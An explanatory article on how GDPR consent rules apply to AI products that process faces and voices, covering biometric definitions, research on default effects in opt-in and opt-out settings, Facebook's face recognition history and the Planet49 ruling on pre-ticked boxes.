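# Bundled consent and default settings in AI products that use biometric data

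## Biometric data in AI products and what the law calls consent

Bundled consent is a single agreement to several things a person might want to decide separately. A default setting controls what happens to a person's data if they do nothing. Software companies have long used both to collect email addresses and browsing records. Both now also determine what AI products do with faces, voices and irises. The stakes differ for this data because a person can't replace their face after a leak as they could a password.

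The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 25 May 2018 and which the United Kingdom kept in nearly identical form after leaving the EU. Its duties fall mostly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Consent is defined more narrowly under the GDPR than in everyday speech, and tapping "I agree" often does not qualify.

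A hypothetical photo app stores its users' pictures and groups them by face. It also makes avatars of its users, unlocks when it recognises the user's face, and trains its models on what people upload. Each of these functions uses faces differently, and the law treats them differently too.

### From a photo to a match

*Biometric recognition*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the steps behind face unlock, which are much the same in any product that recognises people. When a user switches on face unlock, the camera takes a picture, called a sample. An algorithm then extracts features from the sample as a string of numbers that summarises what sets the face apart. The app stores this string as a template for later comparison. Tying the template to a particular person is called enrolment.

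The next morning the user holds up the phone. The app takes a new picture, computes a new string and compares it with the template. *Position* (Marshalkin, 2026), a study of face models, describes one common way to do this. The method treats the two strings as vectors, *a* and *b*, and takes the cosine of the angle between them, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|). The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. Two pictures of one face never give the same numbers, so the system needs a threshold, a score above which it declares a match.

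Wherever engineers set the match threshold, the system will make some mistakes. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that are wrongly accepted, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that are wrongly rejected. Lowering the threshold lets in more strangers, and raising it locks out the owner more often. Under the US standard for most government identity checks, systems must produce at most one false match in 10,000 and should reject fewer than 5% of genuine users. The EU's border system may produce up to one false match in 2,000 but must reject fewer than 1% of genuine travellers.

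Face unlock is verification, a one-to-one comparison that checks whether a face belongs to the person who enrolled. Grouping pictures by face is identification, because it compares one face with many to find whose it is. The photo assistant compares each face in a new picture with the faces already stored and files the picture under the closest match. The app may never have anyone's name, but that makes no difference to the ICO, because it still singles a person out accurately. The app also files the faces of friends and wedding guests, who may never have opened it.

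### Sorting, generating and training

Some products categorise people without identifying them, using a face or a voice to assign a label such as an age or an emotion. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes businesses that read facial expressions to gauge customers' mood or judge job candidates, employers that measure how well their staff concentrate, and online platforms that check ages.

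A generative system makes something new that resembles the person. The photo assistant finds what a handful of the user's pictures have in common and produces an image of the same face in a spacesuit. A voice-cloning system uses recordings of someone's speech to produce sentences in their voice that they never said. Both products work only if the system captures what makes the person recognisable.

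Training is a different use of uploaded pictures. A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, and training adjusts them on many examples so that the model performs better on new ones. When the assistant is trained on uploads, one user's pictures help shape the product for everyone else, though that user may notice no difference.

### When a picture becomes biometric data

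Most photographs of people are personal data but not biometric data. Under Article 4(14) of the GDPR, biometric data must relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, result from "specific technical processing", and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. A holiday picture on a phone meets only the first condition, but the string of numbers that a face recogniser computes from it meets all three.

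The ICO illustrates the boundary between personal data and biometric data with a recorded meeting. An employer may recognise a colleague's voice on the recording, so the recording is personal data, but it is not biometric data because nobody has processed the voice in the relevant way. The employer then buys software that transcribes meetings and attributes each remark to a speaker. The software enrols the staff, stores a template of each voice and compares new speech with the templates. Every stage from enrolment onwards involves biometric data.

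The ICO's *Key data protection concepts* includes processing that lasts a fraction of a second, so a company that computes a face template has processed biometric data even if it deletes the template immediately.

Article 9 of the GDPR adds a second, narrower test. It forbids processing special categories of data, such as data on health, religion and sexual orientation, unless a listed exception applies. Biometric data fall into these categories only when a controller processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". Unlike the definition in Article 4(14), this test therefore depends on the controller's purpose rather than on what the data could be used for.

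Companies have argued that verification falls outside the second test because checking a face against its own template merely authenticates someone. Yoti, a British provider of age and identity checks, made this argument to the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, about the selfie comparison in its account set-up. The AEPD rejected the argument and fined the company, according to the trade news site Biometric Update. The ICO also counts both verification and identification as unique identification. The photo assistant's face unlock and its grouping of pictures both fall under Article 9.

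A product can fall outside Article 9 of the GDPR and still meet the definitions in other biometric laws. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act covers scans of face geometry. Illinois courts have applied it to measurements that companies extract from photographs, whatever the purpose, and damages run from $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Under the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems alongside the GDPR, data need not be able to identify someone to count as biometric. The Act also lists age among the categories into which a "biometric categorisation system" can sort people.

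### Age estimates and voice clones

The best-known disputed case is an age estimate on its own, where the user takes a selfie, a model returns "about 24", and the provider deletes the picture. Those who hold that Article 9 does not apply argue that the system's purpose is to estimate age, not to identify the person. The ICO came to that view in 2022 after a supervised trial with Yoti, and POST, the UK Parliament's science office, says that age estimation generally falls outside the special category rules for the same reason. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, made a similar allowance for systems that only classify people in its 2019 guidance on video cameras. But the ICO expressly left open in its trial whether an age estimate involves biometric data under Article 4(14), and Marshalkin notes that some national authorities now read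 the EDPB's allowance more narrowly.

When a neural network estimates age from a picture, it computes many intermediate numbers that describe the face. The opposing argument is that if those numbers could be used to tell one person from another, they would be biometric data for as long as they existed, whatever the company intended.

Marshalkin tested whether AI models built for other purposes could also match faces. He took 14 models, including age estimators, models that predict traits such as emotion or gender, general vision models and, for comparison, a dedicated face recogniser. He gave them pairs of photographs from three standard collections and checked whether the numbers computed inside each model could show that both photographs were of the same person. One collection paired photographs of a person taken 30 years apart, and another paired a frontal view with a profile. He allowed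 one false match in 100, while the US identity standard allows one in 10,000. The best face recognisers reject fewer than 1% of genuine pairs even at that stricter rate. The age estimators fell about two orders of magnitude short of official standards, and no layer of any of them could usefully match faces.

He then tested whether the age estimators contained hidden information that could be used to match faces. He froze them and trained a new component on top, using pictures labelled by identity, but face-matching performance on the more difficult collections stayed poor.

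Marshalkin discloses that he works for Sumsub, which developed one of the age estimators he tested. His results are good evidence that an age model on its own cannot recognise people. They don't cover a provider that keeps the selfie or runs a face recogniser alongside the age model. Yoti's Spanish case shows how close face recognition and age estimation can be, since the AEPD's complaint concerned the account set-up and not the age estimate. Classifying the data as biometric or not also doesn't settle whether a use is lawful. In July 2025 the French regulator, the CNIL, called age-estimating cameras in tobacco shops "neither necessary nor proportionate" and prohibited them without deciding whether they processed biometric data.

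Voice clones and avatars raise the same dispute in a less developed form. *The sweet voices of robots*, an article in the business magazine Financier Worldwide, concludes that commercial voice cloning typically escapes the GDPR's restrictions on biometric data because its purpose is not to identify the speaker. Privacy Company's consultancy note *Deepfakes and the GDPR* puts a synthetic likeness under Article 9 only where its maker uses face or voice data to identify the person. This seems right on the wording of Article 9, since making a person recognisable to listeners is different from checking who the person is. It is less secure under Article 4(14), because a cloning system has to extract what is distinctive in a voice, and the resulting data may well be able to identify the speaker. A careful company will also want to confirm that the voice belongs to the customer who asks for the clone.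 If it does so by comparing voices, it is doing verification and Article 9 applies.

### Two locks

A controller that wants to use someone's data has to open one lock, and for special category data a second one as well.

Article 6 of the GDPR requires a legal basis for processing any personal data. It lists six: consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests, public task and legitimate interests. Article 9 also bans processing biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*, a practice guide for lawyers, lists ten exceptions. Explicit consent comes first, and most of the others suit hospitals, employers with duties under social security law, courts, public health bodies and researchers.

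The two lists do not match, and this matters for consumer apps. A shop may process a customer's address on the contract basis because it cannot deliver the parcel otherwise, but Article 9 has no such exception. It also has none for legitimate interest, which rests on a balance of interests and a right to object. The EDPB concludes in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) that explicit consent is the only lawful way to process the data when none of the other exceptions fits. The photo assistant can therefore store pictures under its contract with the user, but it almost certainly needs explicit consent to group them by face. This could change, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments have agreed to seek new rules on sensitive data in biometric verification and AI training.

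A controller that meets both conditions must still comply with the rest of the GDPR. The EDPB says that consent cannot justify collecting data not needed for the stated purpose.

### What counts as a yes

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short summary for organisations, states that all four elements must be present. The controller must also obtain consent before processing starts and, if a dispute arises, prove that it did so.

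Consent is *freely given* when the person has a real choice and can refuse without suffering for it. The EDPB gives the example of a photo-editing app that will not run unless the user switches on location tracking and accepts behavioural advertising. Photo editing needs neither, so the user's consent is not freely given, a problem lawyers call conditionality.

Consent is *specific* when it is given for a definite purpose. If a cable network has its subscribers' consent to suggest films based on their viewing records, it has to ask again before letting other companies use those records to target advertising. "Improving user experience" is too vague to count as a purpose, so a company would have difficulty relying on a similar phrase to cover model training.

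For consent to be *informed*, a person must know at least who the controller is, what each use is for, which data it involves, and that they can withdraw. The EDPB also requires a warning about automated decisions and about risky transfers abroad where these occur. Consent is still valid if the first screen of a layered notice gives the essentials but leaves out the contact details of the company's data protection officer. But a company that leaves the purpose off that screen will struggle to show that anyone knew what they were agreeing to.

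The last element, *unambiguous*, concerns the act by which a person agrees. Swiping a bar on the screen or waving at a smart camera counts, provided the screen has made clear that the gesture means agreeing to this particular request. Scrolling down a page never counts, because people scroll for all sorts of reasons. Boxes that the company has ticked in advance do not count either.

Article 9(2)(a) sets a stricter requirement of explicit consent, meaning an express statement of agreement. A yes/no screen can meet it with the text "I, hereby, consent to the processing of my data", but not with "It is clear to me that my data will be processed", which expresses knowledge of the processing without agreement to it. Oral statements, electronic signatures and email replies can also work. For the photo assistant, holding one's face in front of the camera is therefore not enough, because a user can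 do that deliberately without stating anything about templates.

Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, consent must also be as easy to withdraw as to give. The EDPB gives the example of a music festival whose ticket site collects consent to marketing with one click but accepts withdrawals only by telephone, on business days between 8am and 5pm. This breaks the rule even though the call is free. An app that turns on face grouping with one tap must offer a similarly simple way to turn it off in the same app, without making the rest of the service worse.

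When a person withdraws consent, the controller must stop the processing that relied on it, and must delete the data unless another purpose with its own legal basis justifies keeping it. Processing done before the withdrawal remains lawful. The controller may not quietly switch to a different legal basis because consent has become inconvenient.

### Who enforces the rules

Each EU country has at least one independent data protection authority. According to Chambers, these authorities can audit companies, demand information, order changes, ban a particular use of data and impose fines. They may open a case after an individual's complaint, after a referral from another country's authority or on their own initiative. When a company's processing crosses borders, one lead authority handles the case with the others concerned, and if they cannot agree, the EDPB issues a binding decision. The EDPB's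 guidelines are not formally binding but carry great weight in practice. Courts can review the authorities' decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the GDPR means. People can also go to court themselves to claim compensation. The UK's national authority, the ICO, is outside the EDPB system.

### Three senses of "needs"

Companies often explain a scan by saying that the product needs it. This can mean at least three things, and the photo assistant illustrates each.

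| Function | What it does with the face | What it needs the face for | Under Article 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping pictures | Identification | The output the user asked for | Yes |
| Avatars | Generation | The output the user asked for | Contested |
| Face unlock | Verification | Security of the account | Yes |
| Training on uploads | Training | A better model | Depends on what the model learns to do |

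Some products cannot be made without the customer's data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) gives the example of a company that makes ski goggles to the wearer's prescription. The company needs health data about the customer's eyes to grind the lenses, so it asks for explicit consent. The board accepts that consent as free, noting that customers who would rather not share a prescription can buy a standard pair. Similarly, a company cannot make an avatar that looks like a user without that user's likeness.

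Security is a weaker reason to need biometric data, because a PIN or password can also protect an account. The ICO describes an employer that lets staff choose whether to unlock their work devices by face or password, with the face template stored on the device. The employer can therefore secure the devices without requiring anyone's face data.

Sometimes a company needs the data only to improve its product later, and the app would work today without them. The EDPB gives a comparable example from ordinary software, in which an application asks at installation whether it may send crash reports to help improve the software, and the user ticks an optional box or leaves it empty. The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, similarly separates the purposes of voice products. Its *AI voice transcription* calls for a separate check of lawfulness for retraining the model, and treats emotion detection and biometric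 identification as additional operations on top of transcription.

Some avatar tools train a separate copy of the model on one user's pictures to learn the face well enough to draw it. If the company keeps both the copy and the pictures out of its general model, this training only produces the output the user asked for, so it is not "training" in the third sense.

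## How strongly default settings steer people

A photo app could have separate switches for face grouping, face unlock and training on uploads, and the company has to decide whether each one starts on or off. An opt-in setting allows the company to process a user's face data only after they agree, while an opt-out setting allows it until they object.

Default settings often have a large effect on what people end up with, though they would hardly matter if users all knew what they wanted and could change a setting effortlessly. Researchers define the default effect as the difference between the share of people who end up with an option when they have to opt out of it and the share who do when they have to opt in. *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, 2002) cites two cases involving money. Participation in a retirement plan rose from 49% to 86% of new employees when joining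 became the default. Among car owners, 75% kept extra insurance cover when they had to opt out of it, but only 20% took it when they had to opt in.

### Why people stay with a default

In *Partitioning default effects* (2011), Isaac Dinner, Eric Johnson and their colleagues give three explanations for why people keep defaults: changing them takes effort, a default implies a recommendation, and people use the default as a reference point for measuring losses. All three predict that people will keep the default, so to tell them apart, researchers have to test for results that only one of them predicts.

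Keeping a default takes no effort, while changing it means finding the setting, reading it and perhaps filling in a form. If this effort is why people keep defaults, the effect should grow as switching becomes harder and disappear when switching takes no more effort than staying. Governments sometimes create a natural test of this by changing how hard it is to switch. Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

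Users may also take a default setting as advice from people who know the product. If so, its effect should depend on who chose it and what users think of them, and should disappear if users learn that a coin toss decided it. Effort can't explain this pattern, because changing the setting takes the same number of clicks whoever chose it. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had designed the choice.

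The remaining explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. People judge gains and losses relative to the default. A user whose face grouping is already on thinks about losing the sorted albums, while a user whose grouping is off thinks about giving up some privacy. If this is the cause, defaults should still influence people when switching takes one click and everyone knows the preset is arbitrary. Defaults should also affect what people think about while deciding. Dinner and his colleagues found in three experiments that this mechanism can play a major role, and that a default changes the questions people ask themselves before choosing.

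A recent experiment bears mainly on the idea that people treat defaults as information. In *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder (2025) had 306 people play 40 rounds of a game for money. In each round, people chose one of three shapes and earned its area minus its price. The game preselected one shape, and the researchers varied from person to person how often that shape was the best one. They analyzed only the 12 rounds, mixed in among the others, in which the preselected shape was random. On their fitted line, people whose default had always been wrong chose it about 28% of the time, and people whose default had always been right chose it about 44%. People whose default had carried no information chose it about a third of the time, as expected by chance.

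This counts against the view that people have a fixed habit of accepting whatever is preselected. But the players had to wait five seconds before submitting any answer, so accepting the default saved them little time. They also saw after every round what each shape would have paid. Privacy settings don't give that kind of feedback, so a user who leaves AI training on their uploads switched on never learns whether they would have been better off without it.

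### A privacy experiment and its replication

Johnson, Bellman and Lohse ran the early experiment closest to a consent box. At the end of a health survey, they asked 277 members of an online panel for permission to contact them about more surveys. Some people saw an empty box beside "Notify me about more health surveys", and 48.2% agreed. Others saw an empty box beside "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys", and 96.3% left it empty, which counted as agreeing.

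Those two boxes differ in wording as well as in default, so the researchers also showed both versions with the box already ticked. If nobody had read the wording, the results would have swapped. Instead, agreement was 73.8% for the ticked "Notify me" box and 69.2% for the ticked "Do NOT notify me" box. The researchers suggest that a tick alerts some people that they have a decision to make.

A second experiment, with 235 people from the same panel, tested the effects of wording and default separately. Each person saw a "Yes" and a "No" button, with one or neither preselected, and anyone who left both blank was reminded to answer. The default moved agreement by about 30 percentage points and the wording by 15 to 20. People with more education or online experience were not detectably less susceptible, but with about 39 people for each version, the experiment had little power to detect a difference.

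*Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered repeat of the second experiment with 1,920 Americans. The table gives the percentage who agreed to be contacted.

| Wording | Outcome if the person does nothing | Johnson and colleagues | Chandrashekar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Notify me" | No contact | 59.9% | 88.6% |
| "Notify me" | None, must answer | 88.5% | 93.4% |
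| "Notify me" | Contact | 89.2% | 93.1% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | No contact | 44.2% | 33.6% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | None, must answer | 70.8% | 25.3% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | Contact | 76.9% | 27.6% |

Across both wordings, 60.5% agreed under opt-out and 61.1% under opt-in, so the default effect had disappeared. Wording now had a much larger effect, with 91.7% agreeing to the positive version and 28.9% to the negative one. Chandrashekar and colleagues think the small original sample may have exaggerated the effect of the default, and they can't rule out that people's feelings about online surveys have changed in twenty years. Another possible reason is that their participants came from a site where people do surveys for pay, and a default has little influence on people who firmly want more work. The sharp drop in agreement under the "Do NOT" wording is harder to explain unless many people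 misread the question, although the researchers doubt that confusion accounts for it.

They also used the same design to test an offer to send information about organ donation. Under opt-out, 50.2% accepted, compared with 37.3% under opt-in. This is a clear difference, although the paper's abstract lists the test as a failure to find a default effect. The 48% and 96% from 2002 are therefore poor predictors of the effect of any particular consent box.

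### Organ donation

The most famous default experiment held up better. In 2003 Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. When the state's default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors. When the default was to donate, 82% did, and with no default, 79% did. Changing the answer took one click, so effort can explain little of the gap.

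Chandrashekar and colleagues found the same pattern with a smaller effect, with 62.5% choosing to donate under opt-in, 73.5% under opt-out and 69.7% with no default. The odds of agreeing are the number who agree divided by the number who don't. The odds ratio, which is the odds under opt-out divided by the odds under opt-in, was 5.93 in the original study and 1.67 in the replication.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared countries. In four European countries where people had to register as organ donors, the share on record as consenting ranged from about 4% in Denmark to 27.5% in the Netherlands. Among the countries that presumed consent, the lowest share was 85.9%, in Sweden, and most were above 99%. The Netherlands, with fewer than 16 million people, had sent out more than 12 million letters asking people to register, but its rate did not change.

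These figures overstate the effect of defaults, because much of the gap comes from how each system counts consent. A presumed-consent country records everyone who has not objected as consenting, including people who have never heard of the register. The difference in transplants was far smaller. After adjusting for religion, education and medical infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised donations from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16%. Families can object, and doctors may hesitate to act on consent that the person never expressed. According to the field review *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), presumed consent is one of many factors, and countries also need to invest in hospitals and staff for transplants.

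### The average across studies

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled every suitable experiment they could find up to May 2017, which gave them 58 datasets from 35 articles, covering 73,675 people. They compared different outcomes using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The average default effect was *d* = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no outcomes, the share of people who ended up with the option was on average 27 percentage points higher under opt-out than under opt-in.

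The results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, 10 were indistinguishable from zero, and 2 were clearly negative. About 98% of the variation came from something other than sampling error. Effects were larger for consumer decisions, which is relevant to an app, and seemed smaller for environmental ones.

The researchers also had two trained coders rate how likely each experiment's design was to trigger each of the three causes. Defaults had more effect where the coders saw an implied recommendation or a strong sense of the status quo. The effort ratings did not predict the size of the effect, but this is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because experimenters rarely vary it. The other option is usually one click away in a laboratory, but it may be several menus down in an app. Some users have no other option. In 2025, for example, Amazon removed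 a setting on certain Alexa speakers that had kept owners' voice recordings off its servers.

When journals prefer striking results, published averages run high, which is known as publication bias. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for it by looking at whether small studies reported suspiciously large effects, and found no sign that they did. Using one method, they estimated that some large effects might be missing, and adjusting for these raised the average to 0.80. They caution that such tests work poorly when effects vary this much.

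### Turning the average into a percentage

Suppose 40% of the photo app's users would agree to face grouping if they had to opt in. A common method for converting *d* into percentages multiplies *d* by π/√3, or about 1.81, and adds the result to the logarithm of the odds of agreeing under opt-in.

- The odds at 40% are 0.4/0.6 = 0.667, and their logarithm is −0.405.
- The shift is 0.68 × 1.81 = 1.23.
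- The new log-odds are −0.405 + 1.23 = 0.83, which corresponds to odds of 2.29 and a share of 2.29/3.29, or about 70%.

The average effect would raise agreement from 40% to roughly 70%. This calculation assumes that users' underlying inclinations to agree follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, and that the default shifts everyone's inclination by the same amount. Jachimowicz and colleagues used a different formula for yes-or-no outcomes, the arcsine transformation, which gives 73% when applied in reverse. Simply adding their average gap of 27 percentage points to 40% gives 67%.

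The choice of formula matters less than the starting opt-in rate and the size of the effect. If only 5% would opt in, the same *d* yields about 15% under opt-out, a rise of 10 points compared with 30 in the earlier example. The *d* of 0.68 is also an average over experiments whose results vary widely. The odds ratio in the organ-donation replication corresponds to a *d* of about 0.28, which would raise the photo app's rate from 40% to only 53%. A company would have to test its own default to learn its effect, because a meta-analysis can't provide it.

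### Why estimates for all nudges are not estimates for defaults

A default is one kind of nudge, a change in how someone presents a choice that leaves every option available. Other kinds include reminders, clearer labels and messages about what neighbours do. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and three colleagues covered 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications and found an average effect size of *d* = 0.43. Two groups of researchers soon replied that publication bias accounted for most or all of this effect.

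Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed data on nudges by combining many models of how unfavourable results go unpublished, giving more weight to models that fit the data better. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. Nudges in academic papers raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points in trials by two of the largest US nudge units, which test such changes for governments.

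*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a post on the statistical blog Replication Index, points out that 91% of the reported effects are positive. A model that puts the true average near zero therefore implies that researchers found many nudges that backfired and never published them. Such a model reaches that average partly by assuming that true effects are spread evenly on both sides of it. The data would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing and a few worked well. In the corrected models, nudges that work in the intended direction still average between 0.26 and 0.44. This is fair evidence that effects vary, but it does not support the original estimate of 0.43, because the positive half of any spread has a positive average. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects to averaging such different interventions, with or without a correction.

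Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, study p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until its result counts as statistically significant. In their model, small adjustments can bring the published average closer to the truth when journals are very selective. They estimate that p-hacking may have offset up to 54% of the bias in the nudge data. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, looked beyond nudges and combined 269 meta-analyses on health, finance and sustainability. The average effect was 0.173 before correction and 0.063 after it.

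None of these numbers estimates the effect of a default. The closest is Maier and colleagues' result for interventions that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults among other changes. The average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12 when they used all the data, and to 0.23 when they used only the most precise result from each study. With all the data, the results were about equally likely whether or not such nudges work on average. With only the most precise results, they were about three times as likely if the nudges do work. Szaszi and colleagues, who are sceptical about nudges generally, name defaults as one of the few exceptions, citing Jachimowicz and colleagues. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an average of 0.58 across 14 default effects, but the interval runs from 0.17 to 1.00.

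The default effect is probably real but probably smaller than 0.68. The studies behind that figure appeared in the same sort of journals as other nudge research, and Jachimowicz and colleagues used older and weaker checks for bias than the ones that shrank the average for all nudges to 0.04. The 0.04 is not good evidence against the default effect, though, because it averages defaults with other nudges such as posters and reminders.

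### Facebook's face recognition

None of these experiments involved faces or voices. The best-known case that did is Facebook's Tag Suggestions, introduced at the end of 2010. It built face templates from photographs in which friends had tagged a user, then proposed names for the faces in new uploads. The feature identified people on a very large scale, and it was on unless the user found the setting and switched it off. Facebook withdrew it in the EU in 2012 after an audit by the Irish data protection authority.

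In late 2017 Facebook began to move users from its Tag Suggestions setting to a broader one called Face Recognition, but tens of millions still had the old setting when it rewrote its data policy in April 2018. Facebook wrote in the new policy that it would recognise people who had face recognition turned on. In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, filed a complaint alleging that this wording implied users had to opt in, and so deceived the tens of millions whose Tag Suggestions had been on by default. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the case, which also covered many other issues. The FTC objected to how Facebook described the default, but did not claim that having face recognition on from the start was unlawful in itself.

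In September 2019 Facebook turned face recognition off by default for new users and people who still had the old setting. Europeans had already had to choose through consent screens in 2018. In November 2021 the company, by then called Meta, announced that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion face templates. It said that more than a third of its daily users had opted in.

A drop from nearly everyone under opt-out to a third under opt-in is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The 2021 announcement gave no comparable figure for the years when the feature was on by default, so there is no measured baseline. It is also unclear who had opted in. People who already had the newer setting in 2019 seem to have kept whatever position it was in, and for some of them that position dated from the original default. The totals don't match neatly either. Facebook had about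 1.9 billion daily users at the time, and a third of that is some 640 million, well short of a billion templates. People who used Facebook less often may make up the difference.

Much else changed besides the default. By 2019 users had read about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of them, and about a large lawsuit in Illinois over these same templates. The feature had grown from suggesting names to a broader service that could also warn people about photographs of them that they didn't know of. Facebook also announced the new choice in a notice, which draws more attention than a line in a settings menu. To isolate the effect of the default, the company would have had to randomly assign different defaults to otherwise similar new users over the same period. It was well placed to run this experiment, but if it did, it has not published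 the result.

Delta Air Lines reported in 2018 that fewer than 2% of the roughly 25,000 passengers who passed through its international terminal in Atlanta each week opted out of face recognition. There was no opt-in group to compare them with. To opt out, passengers had to speak to a member of staff, often with a queue behind them, instead of changing a setting. Some may not have known that they could. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that signs about face recognition at airports were sometimes missing or out of view, and that notices gave little information on how to opt out. The low opt-out rate could mean that travellers liked the faster boarding or that few of them realised they had a choice, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

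### What people choose without a default

A default changes the choices a company records. Whether it also changes what people want, or only hides it, depends on why they kept the default. A user who took it as good advice has made a decision of sorts, which may be sound if whoever set the default deserves trust. A user who would have switched but couldn't find the menu has not made a decision. Loss aversion is harder to classify, because a user may sincerely prefer the option they have but would have preferred the other just as sincerely had it been the default. Johnson and colleagues argue that people often have no settled preference about privacy and work one out when asked.

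One way to get closer to people's wishes is to preselect neither answer and require a reply. In the organ-donation experiments and the 2002 survey experiment, agreement under this method was much closer to the opt-out figure than to the opt-in one. Johnson and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that opt-out simply records what people want with less bother, because their participants had just volunteered for a survey and mostly liked the idea of taking more. Most Americans likewise approve of organ donation. There is no reason to expect the same approval of a request to train a model on someone's face, so agreement with neither answer preselected might well be nearer the opt-in figure. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021) reports online experiments on cookie banners in which most people agreed whatever the design,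 but fewer did when the privacy-friendly answer was preselected.

Some evidence suggests that nudges mainly move people towards things they already want. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review article, reports that a person's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they wanted the option beforehand, not on whether they are told about the nudge. If that holds for defaults, fewer unwilling users would leave preselected face processing on than the averages suggest. Those who leave it on would still include users with no view, who may be numerous. When Virginia required people to answer the question about organ donation, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided. A setting that is on by default records such people as having agreed.

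## Whether a setting switched on in advance can count as consent

A company that records undecided users as having agreed gets a larger number, but under the GDPR it may not hold a single valid consent from them. The argument for that conclusion is short:

1. Consent requires a clear affirmative act by the person whose data the company wants to use.
2. Leaving a setting as one found it is not an affirmative act.
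3. A setting that was on from the start therefore yields no consent from anyone who merely left it on.

Under Article 4(11) of the GDPR, a person consents "by a statement or by a clear affirmative action". Under Recital 32, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, "[s]ilence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity should not therefore constitute consent." The recital also lists "choosing technical settings" among the acts that can express consent, so a setting can count as consent as long as the user chose it.

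Silence sometimes means yes. When a committee chair asks whether anyone objects to the minutes and nobody speaks, the committee has approved them. This works because everyone heard the question, knows how the chair will take their silence, and can object. Someone who installs a photo app with face grouping already on has usually not been asked about it, so leaving it on does not show consent in the same way.

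A few users may read the description of face grouping in the settings, like the idea and leave it switched on. They agree in the ordinary sense of the word, but the GDPR defines consent as an *indication* of wishes, and they have given none. The company's records about them look the same as its records about users who never opened the menu. The company doesn't have their consent until it asks them and they say yes, which would take one tap.

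The person may still have consented if they did something else that amounts to agreeing. People who sign up for an app download it, type in a name, accept the terms and press "Continue". Companies that defend a preset can point to one of these acts, so the harder disputes are about whether an act done for one purpose can also express consent to something else.

### A lottery and a ticked box

The leading authority is *Planet49* (2019), decided by the Grand Chamber, the large panel that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) convenes for important cases. In September 2013 Planet49, an online gaming company, ran a promotional lottery on a German website. The entry page asked for a name and address and had two checkboxes. The first was empty, and entrants had to tick it to take part, which allowed sponsors to contact them by post, telephone, email or text message. The second, for cookies, was already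 ticked. It allowed an analytics service called Remintrex to track entrants' browsing on advertising partners' websites and choose advertisements to match. Entrants could untick this box and still enter the lottery.

A federation of German consumer organisations sued, and an appeal court sided with the company over the pre-ticked cookie box. According to the legal blog Law & Religion UK's *CJEU declares pre-checked boxes for cookie consent illegal* (2019), the appeal court found that users would realise they could untick the box and that the text beside it was clear enough. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had doubts and referred the question to the CJEU.

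The CJEU ruled that the entrants had not validly consented. It read the word "indication" as pointing to active behaviour. It also reasoned that nobody can tell objectively whether a person who left a tick in place meant to agree, because that person may not have read the text or even noticed the box. The court held that pressing the button to enter the lottery was not enough either, since consent has to relate specifically to the processing in question.

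The lottery took place before the GDPR applied, and the older directive did not mention a clear affirmative action. The CJEU reached the same result under both laws and noted that the GDPR is stricter. It also made no difference whether the cookies stored personal data, because the EU's cookie rules protect a user's device either way. The ban on pre-ticked boxes therefore applies to advertising cookies and face templates alike, though face templates also need an express statement of consent under Article 9.

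One objection to the CJEU's practical reason is that a tick the user makes is also poor evidence of consent. Most people in the cookie-banner experiments of Graßl and colleagues agreed whatever the design, and it is unlikely that they had all thought about it. Advocate General Szpunar (2019), in the advisory opinion the judges received before deciding, answered that requiring people to tick a box does not prove they made an informed decision but makes it far more probable. A pre-ticked box also counts people who ignored the request as consenting, and the experiments on defaults suggest there can be many of them.

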